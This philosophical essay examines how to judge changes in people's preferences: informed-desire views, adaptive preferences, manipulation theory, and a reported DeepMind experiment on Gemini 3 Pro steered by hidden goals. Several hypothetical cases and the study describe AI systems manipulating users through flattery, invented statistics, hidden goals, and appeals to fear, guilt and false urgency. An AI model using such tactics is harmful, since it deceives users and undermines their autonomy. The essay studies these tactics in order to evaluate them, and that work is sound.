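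Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons as well as their choices, and pointing out inconsistencies to them. If a participant says she has stopped considering a patient's drinking because addiction is an illness, we have reason to treat her new answer as a revision. We have less reason to do so if she has no idea why she switched. But asking her which answer should stand doesn't avoid the choice between her earlier and later selves, because she will reply with the preferences she has when we ask.

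## Informed, endorsed and adaptive preferences

Many philosophers would ask what the student would want if she were better placed to judge, for example if she knew more or had worked out which of her wants she approves of, rather than choose between her earlier and later preferences. This approach still starts from the wants she already has. Those wants are suspect in people who grew up with very little, because people often learn not to want what they can't have.

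### What she would want if she knew more

People sometimes want things that would do them no good. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, mentions a woman who is desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. Full-information views handle such cases by asking what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts. The argument is:

1. What is good for a person depends on what she herself wants or cares about.
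2. Her actual wants may rest on ignorance, false beliefs or bad reasoning, and satisfying such wants may not benefit her.
3. The wants she would have without those faults would still be her own.
4. So what is good for her is what she would want without those faults.

According to *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, the thought behind the first premise is that we shouldn't evaluate someone's life by ends completely alien to her own.

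In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed a procedure for finding these wants, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person reflects repeatedly on the available facts, while nobody impresses her, rewards her, punishes her or uses evaluative language. A desire is rational if it would survive this process or arise from it. Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, lists four kinds of mistake that Brandt expected the process to remove:

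- desires that depend on false beliefs
- generalisations from untypical examples
- attitudes that a culture passes on but that experience wouldn't produce
- wants that early deprivation has exaggerated, as with a rich man who grew up in the Depression and still eats stale bread to save for his old age

Suppose the student turned against law because the chatbot told her a false story about a young solicitor's breakdown. On Brandt's definition, her distaste is irrational if it would fade once she had thought about enough ordinary legal careers, but rational if it would survive that reflection, even though a falsehood produced it. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has to consider how she acquired the distaste as well as whether it would last.

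In Peter Railton's 1986 account, a person's good is what an informed adviser would want him to want in his actual situation. The adviser is the person himself, but fully informed and free of errors in reasoning. Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids instead. This account suits changes of preference because the adviser judges the person's wants directly. For the student, we would ask whether someone with her character and a vivid knowledge of both careers would want her to want carpentry.

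Nussbaum objects that such procedures depend on values their designers don't acknowledge. Brandt thought reflection would remove aversions to collecting rubbish or marrying someone of another race, because these aversions come from culture. But an aversion to cruelty and a love of free speech, which he wanted to keep, may also come from culture. And calling the rich man's thrift "exaggerated" requires a view about how much thrift is reasonable. John Harsanyi, an economist with a similar theory, openly excluded sadism, envy and malice, even when well informed.

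David Enoch has asked why full-information theorists correct people's wants at all. In a passage quoted in Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, he points out that we check a watch's batteries because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, if a person's wants make things good for her, it isn't clear why her mistakes should matter. According to Shemmer's *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011), James Griffin holds that desires should respond to what is good. That would explain why they need correcting, but it gives up the premise that wants make things good. A defender of that premise could reply that a woman may want a happy marriage with her sweetheart, and that correcting her beliefs can show her that she can't have one.

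### One judge for every life

An informed adviser has to compare lives that the person hasn't led. Connie Rosati and David Sobel both doubt that anyone could do this. *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Norlin 1995), a review of Rosati's article of the same name, sets out her two arguments.

Rosati argues first that a person may not care what her adviser wants. Someone who bluntly lists her friends' faults may have no idea how much this hurts them. Her adviser could understand it only by empathising with the friends. But if the person herself has no empathy, an empathetic adviser's wishes may mean nothing to her.

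She also argues that such an adviser may be impossible. Choosing peach ice cream over liquorice leaves your tastes as they were, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness also means choosing which sensibilities to develop. Each life can be fully appreciated only by a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to adapt so completely to each that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

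Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the whole approach unworkable, and *Against utilitarianism* outlines the argument. If some experiences teach things that can't be learned any other way, the judge has to live each life rather than read about it. If she lives them in turn and remembers them all, she begins the second life knowing things the actual person wouldn't know, so she won't experience it as that person would. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she ends up with several judgments that may conflict and no obvious way to choose between them.

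Gwern replies that Sobel requires a judge who never makes a mistake, which no ethical theory can supply. Norlin adds that Rosati's arguments count only against views that require a person to know everything about her options, not against a view based on what she would want if she knew as much as she is capable of knowing.

This seems enough for the student, who could spend a month in a workshop and a month in a law office. But the student may have a different preference after a year in each, so anyone who uses the weaker standard has to say how much information is enough. Gwern also notes that these theories resemble coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that a powerful AI system should pursue what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Sobel's objections may therefore apply to that proposal too.

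### Wanting to want it

Someone can know all the facts and still have wants she would rather be without. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Harry Frankfurt described an addict who wants a drug and also wants not to act on that want. Frankfurt called a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire. He was explaining free will and what makes someone a person, so using his idea to judge changes of preference needs an extra premise, the third below:

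1. People have desires about which of their desires should move them.
2. A desire that someone wants to be moved by is her own in a way that an unwelcome craving is not.
3. When someone's desires conflict, we should judge what is good for her by those that are most fully her own.
4. So a change of preference benefits her if, on reflection, she endorses the new preference, and harms her if she rejects it.

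On this view, a smoker who loses the taste for cigarettes benefits if she wanted to lose it. The student's new desire to be a carpenter benefits her if she is glad to have it, but harms her if she keeps daydreaming about workshops and wishes she could stop.

The main difficulty is that whoever changes a person's preference may also cause them to endorse the change, as when Alice's AI assistant soothed her worries until she was happy to eat badly. Requiring the endorsement to be informed helps somewhat. We could show Alice the medical evidence, explain why her assistant soothed her, and see whether she still approves. But this may not work if the assistant has also taught her to distrust doctors.

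Whether a change counts as a benefit or a harm can also depend on how far someone reflects on their desires. Suppose a man wants to bet on horses but wishes he didn't want to. When he thinks about that wish, he decides it comes from a joyless upbringing and would like to be rid of it. A chatbot then talks him out of betting. This is a benefit judged by his second-order desire not to want to bet, but it may be a harm judged by his third-order desire to lose that wish.

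Frankfurt thought a person could end the series of higher-order desires by identifying decisively with one desire. Gary Watson objected in "Free Agency" (1975) that a higher-order desire is only another desire, so it isn't clear what gives it authority over the rest. Decisiveness is also a poor sign of independence, because cult recruiters try to produce it.

### Better off, as judged by themselves

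In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves", a standard that seems easier to apply. A nudge steers people without removing any of their options, for example by enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out.

*Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) discusses what it means for people to be better off by their own judgment. The meaning is clear enough when people already know what they want. Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medicine but forgets, so his doctor sends him text messages. Ted wants to quit smoking but can't, until gruesome pictures on the packets put him off. Both men approve of the nudge, both before and after it.

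Whether a change counts as a harm or a benefit can depend on whether it is judged by the person's earlier or later preferences. Jonathan, for example, enjoys talking on the phone while driving. A series of vivid warnings makes him stop, and now he can't imagine why anyone would do it. The warnings left him worse off by his earlier preferences, because he gave up something he enjoyed, but better off by his later ones.

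Mary has no preference between two health plans before her employer enrols her in one. Afterwards she prefers whichever plan she has, whether it is the cheap one with limited cover or the expensive one with better cover. Sunstein accepts that the standard doesn't settle which plan is better. He suggests investigating people's welfare directly, or finding out what informed people pick when they have to make an active choice. The standard still rules out nudges that people dislike afterwards, but he admits that this may not be very comforting, and recalls the end of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother.

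In *Better off, as judged by themselves*, Sugden (2017) doubts that the later judgment is settled either. He uses Sunstein's example of Thomas, whose doctor persuades him to have an operation by stressing what he could lose without it. If Thomas reads a medical website that stresses the risks just before the operation, he may wish he had refused. Since his judgment depends on how someone presents the facts, we can't use it to decide how his doctor should have presented them.

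Sugden thinks the standard therefore needs latent preferences, meaning a settled inner ranking that would emerge if people were fully informed and made no errors. He argues that psychology gives us no reason to believe in such a ranking. In one of Sunstein's own examples, Gretchen happily eats high-calorie lunches until her employer puts the salads at the front of the cafeteria, and then she happily eats salad. She makes no mistake in either case, so correcting mistakes wouldn't reveal which lunch she really prefers.

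*Banishing the Inner Econ and Justifying Paternalistic Nudges* makes the related complaint that the standard conflicts with behavioural economists' own finding that people construct preferences when they face a choice. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, see the same problem for AI assistants, since it is unclear how to serve a person's preferences when those preferences conflict across contexts. They would instead hold AI to the standards of a good assistant, which people other than the user would help to set.

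Sunstein replies that many people do have settled goals and merely lack information or self-control. When he asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control issue, large or small, 70% said yes. Sugden answers that this sets a very low threshold, and that the question itself nudged people by first saying that many people believe they have such an issue. He would rather count how many people use tools to restrain themselves. At a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, gamblers could lock themselves out with a "panic button". They locked about 3,000 accounts a week, or only one for every 900 users, though some gamblers who want to stop may be unable to press the button.

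Sugden's objection is much stronger for Mary and Thomas than for Luke, and we can check which kind of case we have. If Thomas gives the same answer after hearing the facts presented both ways, we have some reason to trust his judgment. If his answer keeps changing, this standard doesn't determine a verdict.

### The fox and the grapes

A stable preference can still be a poor guide if it reflects what someone could get. Jon Elster modelled adaptive preferences on the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He calls a preference adaptive if someone unconsciously comes to think less of an option because it is out of reach. He excludes preferences that people cultivate deliberately, learn from experience or are manipulated into by others. Adaptive preferences tend to reverse when circumstances change, whereas preferences based on learning tend to last. For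 example, a person with adaptive preferences might prefer the city while living there and the country after moving.

Nussbaum thinks Elster's account includes too much. Children who want to fly like birds, or to be great opera singers, usually drop these wishes without noticing and are better off for it. The account also leaves out people who never wanted what they lack. The economist Amartya Sen cites a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after a famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as ill or indifferent. Only 2.5% of the widows did, although they were generally in worse health. Many of the widows may never have expected anything better.

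Nussbaum judges habitual preferences by their content. She lists central capabilities, which are real opportunities such as being well nourished, being safe from violence and taking part in politics. Her theory of what a society owes its members gives no weight to a habitual preference for going without one of these, but it does give weight to an equally habitual preference for having it.

Serene Khader also uses a standard of welfare, but a vaguer one. *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of her 2011 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, quotes her definition of an adaptive preference: it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, it formed in conditions that don't support flourishing, and we believe the person might give it up after examining it and living in better conditions. Khader denies that such preferences have to be irrational or unconscious.

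In one hypothetical case, two women never went to school and say they don't mind. Asha begged to go when she was seven, but her father refused, and by ten she was saying that school was for girls who couldn't cook. Meena grew up in a village where no girl went to school, and it never occurred to her to want to go. In another case, Daniel lost his sight at twenty and says at forty that he wouldn't want it back.

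| Account | Asha | Meena | Daniel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elster | Adaptive | Not adaptive, since she gave up no desire | Adaptive only if he unconsciously came to value sight less because he couldn't have it |
| Nussbaum | Adaptive | Adaptive | Disputed |
| Khader | Adaptive if lacking school prevents basic flourishing and she might change her mind | The same as for Asha | Not adaptive if he can flourish without sight |

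Khader warns against three mistakes that an outsider could make about Asha and Meena. The outsider might mistake resignation for a preference, when a woman only means that nobody is offering her a school place. They might overlook a trade-off, such as a choice between lessons and the work that feeds her children. Or they might mistake a different way of life for a deprived one, which is also the most likely mistake about Daniel.

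Begon's *Disability, Rationality, and Justice* reports that disabled people on average rate their own welfare no lower than other people rate theirs, and that some refuse cures. They know better than anyone what their lives are like, but someone who suspects they have adapted will treat that experience as a reason to doubt them. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes defends what her *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu* calls the "mere-difference" view of disability. She objects that Nussbaum's approach treats a physical disability as the lack of a basic good, and so has to dismiss the preferences of people who are content with their disability.

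*What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015), also by Begon, argues that the approach need not exclude all such people, but warns that it could be circular. Nussbaum wants people with reliable preferences to agree on the central capabilities. But if valuing those capabilities is what makes someone's preferences reliable, nobody's disagreement with the list could count.

Nussbaum also has evidence that doesn't depend on the list. Women who learn to read are glad of it and don't want to go back, which suggests they have learned something about the value of reading. But Daniel has lived both with and without sight, and he doesn't want to go back either. If experience of both conditions supports the women's judgment, it supports his too. That wouldn't make it permissible to blind other people, and Barnes (2009) denies that her view permits causing disability. Unwillingness to go back isn't conclusive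 either. After an AI system turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, he wouldn't have wanted to go back to being a sceptic. Nussbaum recognises the general problem that a political system could try to justify itself by pointing to desires it had created.

### Protecting preferences or overriding them

In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India, Nussbaum met severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to question it. Afterwards they were much less content. They demanded clean water and electricity from the local government, protected their food from flies and washed more often. Compared with their earlier state, the programme made them worse off by the standard of contentment but better off by the standard of hygiene.

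An official who respected only the women's existing preferences would have had little reason to run the programme. Similarly, a health service that relied on people's own complaints would have treated the widowers in Sen's example before the widows. Protecting existing preferences can therefore entrench the injustice that produced them. But an official who overrides those preferences claims to know better than the women what is good for them, and may be wrong. Barnes, quoted by Begon, warns that the idea of adaptive preference can "simply entrench pre-existing biases" when misapplied.

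Nussbaum tries to avoid paternalism by arguing for opportunities that people are free to decline. A woman may choose a traditional life as long as she could have chosen otherwise. Nussbaum mentions Hamida Khala, a Muslim woman who regretted giving up the veil but strongly opposed making other women wear it. Optional opportunities protect people's choices but can still change their preferences. A new school may change what girls want even if nobody has to attend.

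*What are Adaptive Preferences?* makes the label somewhat less insulting by separating the claim that a preference is a poor guide to someone's own interests from the claim that it is a poor guide to what society owes her. A hungry widow who gives her food to her children may be acting rationally, especially if they will support her later. But her contentment gives a government no reason to spend less on her health. This is a convincing account of what she is owed, but it doesn't settle whether anyone should try to change her mind.

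Khader responds to the charge of paternalism by arguing that outsiders should deliberate with the people they hope to help. The outsiders start with a vague, minimal idea of flourishing, and the two sides work out what it means in that place and what needs to change. Khader thinks this is possible because oppressed people rarely lose all desire for what is good for them. They fail to claim it in some parts of life but quietly insist on it in others. Sometimes a person's conditions need to change but her preferences don't. In Khader's example, a woman has unprotected sex and risks HIV infection rather than anger the husband who provides her income and physical security. Khader thinks she doesn't prefer unprotected sex, so there is little point in trying to improve her preferences.

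A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews questions whether such cases involve adaptive preferences, since nothing is wrong with what the woman wants. Khader concedes that her reply is harder to apply to people who really don't want to flourish. The reviewer suggests considering how these people's preferences harm others by reinforcing oppression. That would be a reason to protect others, but it wouldn't show that changing the preferences was good for the people who held them.

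Khader's approach seems better than either protecting every preference or replacing the ones an expert dislikes, because the women can correct the outsider's idea of a good life. It is still somewhat paternalistic, since the outsider decides when to start the conversation and brings a minimum standard to it. If the outsider also controls the money for the new well, the women may agree with whatever they think will get it built.

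### Making these standards usable

Suppose a charity wants to know whether its literacy classes benefit women like Meena, and plans to judge by what they would want under better conditions. It first has to specify those conditions, because Meena might want one thing after hearing what literate women earn, another after six months of classes, and another if she no longer feared her husband's reaction. Requiring that she be "fully informed" doesn't settle which of these the charity should use, or whether she must also endorse her new ambitions.

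The charity can't interview an idealised Meena to find out what she would want, but it can offer the real Meena a trial of the classes and ask her again afterwards. The interviews should be private, because Nussbaum notes that women in oppressive surroundings often say different things to people they trust than they say in front of those who have power over them. Sugden's objection gives the charity a reason to ask the same question in several ways, sometimes stressing what the classes offer and sometimes what she would have to give up for them.

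The charity also needs a rule for conflicting results. Suppose 100 women try the classes. Afterwards, 70 want to continue, 20 want to stop, and 10 change their answer with the wording of the question. The charity could go by the majority and call the classes a benefit to the group, or it could judge each woman's case separately and record 10 as undetermined. It also has to decide what to conclude about a woman who wants to continue but wishes she had never started. If it chooses a rule after seeing the results, it can pick the one that makes its classes look best.

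## Judging how the change came about

The charity that runs literacy classes could ask how the classes changed the women's wishes, rather than which of those wishes to trust. It could ask whether the women chose to come, and whether anyone lied to them, frightened them or stopped them from leaving. The main attraction of process standards is that such questions can have clear answers even when a woman's earlier and later preferences conflict.

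### Three people who come to love jazz

One proposal comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The proposal treats some changes of values as legitimate and others as illegitimate, whatever the new values are. The term "legitimate" comes from political philosophy, where an institution's legitimacy depends on its procedures.

Three cases illustrate the idea. Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects that his friend, who loves jazz, hears something he is missing. He spends weeks listening closely and gradually comes to love it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz, and its leaders use drugs and psychological pressure until she loves it too. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system shows Finley a series of videos about its joys, and within weeks Finley is obsessed.

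All three end up with the same preference, so the preference itself can't explain why Elsa's case seems so much worse than Daniel's. The proposed explanation is that Daniel determined the change himself and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it at any point. Elsa may have chosen to attend her first meeting, but the cult then undermined her ability to choose. Finley's case is somewhere in between, because nobody forced Finley to watch, but Finley never set out to explore jazz, and the recommender served a company's commercial interests and may have encouraged compulsive watching.

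The student's switch from law to carpentry meets this criterion fairly well, since she started the conversations and could have ended them. But if the chatbot made up statistics about unhappy lawyers, her freedom to stop protected her less than it seemed to, because people can correct their course only if they have some idea where they are being led.

One critic of the proposal replies that a person's basic values are the ones she would never want to lose, so only her means of achieving them should change. But the critic concedes that real people aren't coherent enough to have fixed basic values, so we still need a way to judge the changes they go through.

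Another critic compares some changes to crossing a hanging bridge where stopping halfway is dangerous. For example, an alcoholic might enter a clinic that won't let him leave for a month, and be glad of that rule both before and after his stay. He chose the change but gave up the power to correct it, so the two parts of the criterion conflict. The proposal's defender grants that people sometimes benefit from binding themselves, but accepts that the criterion will rule out some good changes. For instance, it would normally forbid pressing a button that made everyone peaceful.

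### Preventing a change

If people are entitled to change their values, preventing them from doing so can also wrong them. A society that arbitrarily stopped people from taking up new pursuits would be authoritarian even if it never altered anyone's preferences. John Stuart Mill's argument for liberty supports this. People have often been wrong about what is valuable, so they have reason to protect their ability to change their minds.

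Such an obstruction can arise without anyone intending it. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes "value collapse", in which people adopt a simple measure of something they care about and then stop noticing what it leaves out. A pupil who cares about learning may start to watch her grades and stop noticing her curiosity, which grades don't measure.

AI systems could make this worse. A recruiter reading job applications may realise that the company needs a quality it never listed, but a system that scores applications against the original list will leave that quality out. Similarly, an AI assistant that chooses a new hobby for George by his recorded tastes will rarely suggest one he would have to learn to love.

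It is less clear that George's assistant wrongs him. He can still join a choir on his own, and he is no worse off than if the assistant had suggested nothing. The complaint is stronger against a system that is hard to avoid, such as one that filters nearly everything he reads.

### What makes influence manipulative

Most philosophical work on bad ways of changing minds concerns manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten tactics that people commonly call manipulative, including guilt trips, nagging, exaggeration and making someone doubt her own judgment. Philosophers disagree about what these tactics have in common.

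One way to define manipulation is as influence that bypasses reason. Taken literally, this definition excludes most manipulative tactics. Subliminal advertising would fit if it worked as well as people imagine, but someone who gives in to nagging knows exactly what is happening and has usually thought about it. Counting any non-rational influence as manipulative includes too much, because it would condemn gruesome pictures on cigarette packets and even dressing up for a first date. We could count some appeals to emotion as rational, but we would then need a way to decide which ones, and the definition was supposed to provide that.

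Another problem is that manipulators often rely on their target's reasoning. Suppose a candidate with no religious beliefs quotes scripture so that devout voters will think he is one of them. Believing this, they reasonably conclude that he shares their concerns, and his trick works only because they draw that conclusion.

Robert Noggle's account handles this case better. In 1996 he proposed that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. The candidate gives the voters a false belief, and a guilt trip makes someone feel guiltier than she should. Nagging is again the hard case, because a parent who finally buys the phone may have no false beliefs or misplaced feelings. In 2025 Noggle extended the account to cover such pressure, which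 he thinks works by getting people to act against their own better judgment, a different kind of mistake.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentional, hidden influence on someone's decisions that targets and exploits their vulnerabilities. Suppose a company shows a psychiatrist's advertisements only to people it suspects are depressed, at the times of day when they are likely to feel worst. Every word may be true, but these people don't know why they are seeing the advertisements. The definition suits online platforms well because platforms can detect such vulnerabilities and people rarely notice how an app selects what it shows them.

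Open guilt trips are a counterexample. Susser and colleagues reply that these are usually failed attempts at hidden influence, because once someone notices the pressure, she can take it into account like any other fact. That seems too optimistic, since people can recognise guilt and still be unable to resist it.

All of these accounts are awkward to apply to chatbots because they were written to describe manipulators who have intentions. Michael Klenk's view may fit better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that manipulators influence people without caring whether the method shows them good reasons. A company that trains a chatbot only to win users' approval could be negligent in this way without wanting to deceive anyone.

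The encyclopedia also describes Anne Barnhill's suggestion that, for many practical purposes, we can leave the definition of manipulation unsettled, identify the feature of an influence that worries us and ask whether that feature is bad. This is useful for testing chatbots, because testers can count false claims or appeals to guilt without agreeing on what manipulation is.

Even a correct definition of manipulation wouldn't settle whether a particular act was wrong overall. If an interrogator plays on a terrorist's emotions to find a bomb before it explodes, most philosophers would say saving lives outweighs whatever is wrong with the manipulation. Some would say there is nothing wrong with it in such a case.

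### How a person came to have a preference

Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation is harmful because it undermines autonomy, the capacity to make one's own decisions. Citing the philosopher John Christman, they say autonomy has two conditions. The competency condition is that a person can think through her choices and act on them. The authenticity condition is that she would endorse her values on reflection. Since influence can also lead her to endorse them, some philosophers add a condition about how she came to hold those values.

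Alfred Mele argues for such a condition in *Autonomous Agents* (1995) with a story about two philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day and loves it. Beth is just as talented, but after years of careful reflection she values many other things above philosophy. Their dean wants more work from Beth, so he hires brainwashers who give her Ann's values without her knowledge. Beth now wants to work all day and approves of wanting it, as Ann does. If autonomy depended only on a person's present state of mind, Ann and Beth would be equally autonomous, which is hard to believe.

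Mele concludes that how a person acquired a value matters. Roughly, she doesn't hold it autonomously if the process bypassed her capacities for controlling her own mental life, she can't in practice give the value up, and she didn't arrange the process herself. This standard counts against what happened to Beth, but it wouldn't if she had hired the brainwashers herself.

Christman's condition, set out in "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991), depends on the person's own view of the process. She is autonomous with respect to a desire if she didn't resist the way it developed when she attended to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended. Her reflection must also be minimally rational and free of influences that impair it. Elsa's delight in her love of jazz doesn't show that she meets this condition if the cult's drugs and pressure have damaged her ability to think about how she acquired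 it.

Both conditions are hard to apply. Mele's requires knowing whether someone could give up a value she may never have tried to give up. Christman's requires knowing what she would have thought of a process she probably didn't notice. We could approximate Christman's test for the student by showing her the transcripts, pointing out the flattery and checking the statistics, and then asking whether she minds how the chatbot persuaded her. Her answer would be good evidence only if the conversations hadn't also changed her view of flattery.

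*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that people can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, so whether an online platform reduces people's autonomy has to be tested. Manipulation may even increase autonomy, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that opens up new careers and teaches her to think more critically. One could reply that the teacher still undermined her autonomy for a while. Susser and colleagues would add that even well-meant manipulation harms people by hiding from them why they act as they do, though they accept that a large enough benefit can outweigh this harm.

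### Four test cases

These standards disagree about some ordinary kinds of influence:

| Case | Does it bypass reason? | Does it induce a faulty mental state? | Is it hidden exploitation? | Can the person direct or stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents read to a four-year-old every night, and she grows up loving books | Largely, since she is too young to weigh reasons | No | No | Hardly |
| A therapist cures a man's fear of flying through gradual exposure | Largely, since the fear fades with practice | No, it removes one | No | Yes |
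| A photograph of a drowned child leads a woman to favour admitting refugees | Yes, if every appeal to emotion does | Only if it misleads her | Only if someone aimed it at a weakness of hers | Partly |
| In 1970, a doctor honestly persuades a patient that stress caused her stomach ulcer | No | Disputed | No | Yes |

Any standard based on self-determination has trouble with small children, because they can't choose their upbringing and it would be absurd to call all of it illegitimate. Mele's condition avoids this result, since a four-year-old has few capacities for self-control to bypass. Christman's condition lets the child decide, as an adult, whether she minds how she was raised, but someone who grew up in a cult may not mind either. A more promising difference is that learning to read gives a child the means to question whatever else her parents taught her, while a cult tries to take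 such means away.

In the therapy case, the man's consent matters more than whether the method engages his reason. Carroll and colleagues (2023) argue that someone who knows about an influence and meaningfully agrees to it is being persuaded rather than manipulated. Their example is a person who asks a recommender system to get her to learn more mathematics. Still, agreeing to one change doesn't mean agreeing to every change. The man asked to lose his fear of flying, and he could reasonably object if the therapist also made him dependent on weekly sessions.

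The photograph example shows why it matters whether an emotion fits the facts. If many children are drowning, the woman's grief makes her appreciate something she may already have known as a statistic. If someone staged the photograph, her grief is based on a falsehood. If a news feed showed it to her because she had recently lost a child, Susser and colleagues could object to the targeting even if the photograph was genuine.

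The doctor's argument was honest and used the best evidence of the time, but doctors now know that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers. People who accept accounts like Noggle's disagree about whether he gave the patient a "faulty" belief in the relevant sense. Some think manipulation means inducing a state that the influencer regards as faulty, by which standard the doctor did not manipulate the patient. Others think the state has to be faulty in fact, which seems to make him a manipulator unless they add a further condition. The first version is better for judging people but harder to apply to a chatbot, because it requires deciding what, if anything, the chatbot regards as false.

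Conversely, true statements can mislead. Carroll and colleagues point out that someone who doesn't want you to board a plane could tell you about real recent crashes and leave you with an exaggerated idea of the danger. Checking whether each sentence is true would miss this manipulation and wrongly flag the honest doctor.

### Process harm and outcome harm

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. They hold that manipulation always involves process harm, because it damages a person's autonomy or the integrity of her thinking even if nothing bad results. Rational persuasion, in their view, involves no process harm, but it can still lead to a harmful outcome when people lack information, for example if they don't know that a child is allergic to an ingredient in a nutritious meal.

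Rational persuasion also has to suit its audience. If a chatbot gives a patient an argument full of technical terms she can't follow, El-Sayed and colleagues would call this manipulation disguised as rational persuasion, even if the argument is sound. They see little process harm in personalisation itself. Telling someone with a history of burnout why she in particular should take a break can be part of good persuasion.

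Besides the wide agreement that manipulation is wrong, they give practical reasons for focusing on process. Outcomes have many causes, so manipulative behaviour is easier to find and fix than its effects are to trace. Companies have also mostly neglected such behaviour. They also expect process harm to lead to outcome harm, because manipulated people make less informed choices. If that is right, developers could predict much of the harm from transcripts alone, before releasing a model.

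### Measuring the two separately

A Google DeepMind team that included some of the same researchers has since measured both. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine experiments on the language model Gemini 3 Pro, covering three domains (public policy, finance and health) in each of three countries. The experiments had 10,101 participants, with 3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India.

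Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. They might rate a policy, divide an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or say which of two invented food supplements they preferred. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three conditions:

- Explicit steering: the model had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and instructions to use manipulative tactics.
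- Non-explicit steering: the model had the same kind of hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. Its instructions told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.
- Control: participants read information cards and didn't talk to a model.

Each conversation lasted at least five exchanges. Participants then gave their view again and decided whether to act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment. Anyone whose first view opposed the goal counted as "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. Anyone else counted as "strengthened" if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the goal's end of the scale.

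The results are odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't. Each ratio divides the odds in one condition by the odds among people who read cards, so a ratio of 1 means the odds were the same. In finance, 316 people in the explicit condition strengthened their view and 328 didn't, while among those who read cards, 99 did and 489 didn't. The odds ratio is 4.76, although the percentages, 49% and 17%, differ by a factor of only about three. Each cell below gives the explicit condition first and the non-explicit one second. An asterisk means the 95% confidence interval excludes 1.

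| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened view | 1.46\*, 1.39\* | 4.76\*, 3.53\* | 1.04, 0.73\* |
| Flipped view | 2.10\*, 1.83\* | 3.44\*, 3.05\* | 1.42\*, 0.79 |
| Commitment without money, such as signing a petition | 1.34\*, 1.25\* | 1.20, 1.16 | 1.07, 1.05 |
| Commitment of money, such as a donation | 1.25, 1.25 | 1.52\*, 1.38\* | 1.16, 1.02 |

The model influenced people most in finance and least in health. Results also differed significantly in 22 of the 24 comparisons between India and the UK or the US. In health and public policy, for example, Indian participants strengthened their views less often but committed to action more often.

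Akbulut and colleagues measured process harm only in the public policy conversations, using another language model to look for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of the tested model's replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Yet the two conditions didn't differ significantly on any of the four public policy outcomes.

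The results for individual cues were also mixed. People were less likely to change their views in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when the model disparaged some group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. These are only correlations. The model may have appealed to guilt when a participant was already resisting, in which case guilt didn't cause the failure to persuade.

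Manipulation may still be effective despite these findings. In finance, explicit steering strengthened significantly more views than non-explicit steering did, and in health it both strengthened and flipped more, but nobody counted cues in those conversations. The existing cue counts are also uncertain, because the judging model was right 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on a deliberately difficult set.

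The 8.8% figure also doesn't measure how often the model manipulates people unprompted, because the model was still pursuing a hidden goal. In the closest thing to an unprompted condition, the researchers told the model only to help simulated users decide. Cues appeared in 1.9% of its replies to these users, compared with 22.3% under non-explicit steering and 64.5% under explicit steering.

### What the cards and the outcome measure do to the verdict

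The information cards, like the model, favoured the option that the researchers had assigned. The odds ratios therefore measure how much more a conversation changed people's views than one-sided cards did, which can differ greatly from the conversation's total effect.

The difference matters most in health, where the cards were reviews by earlier users and were unusually persuasive. They flipped 46% of the people who had disagreed with them, while the model under non-explicit steering flipped 41%. Compared with the cards, the model seems to have had no extra influence. But if only 5% of people would have flipped without reading anything, the same model would seem very influential compared with that baseline. A balanced set of cards would give another answer, and would be a better comparison for anyone who wants to know how a biased chatbot differs from a fair source.

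The outcome measure raises a bigger problem. Akbulut and colleagues use changes in belief and behaviour as a proxy for outcome harm, but they acknowledge that these changes may result from honest persuasion as well as manipulation, so they call the measure "persuasive efficacy". They suggest that the model did so well in finance partly because talking to it helped people engage with technical details. If so, some of the largest effects in the study may be partly due to people learning something.

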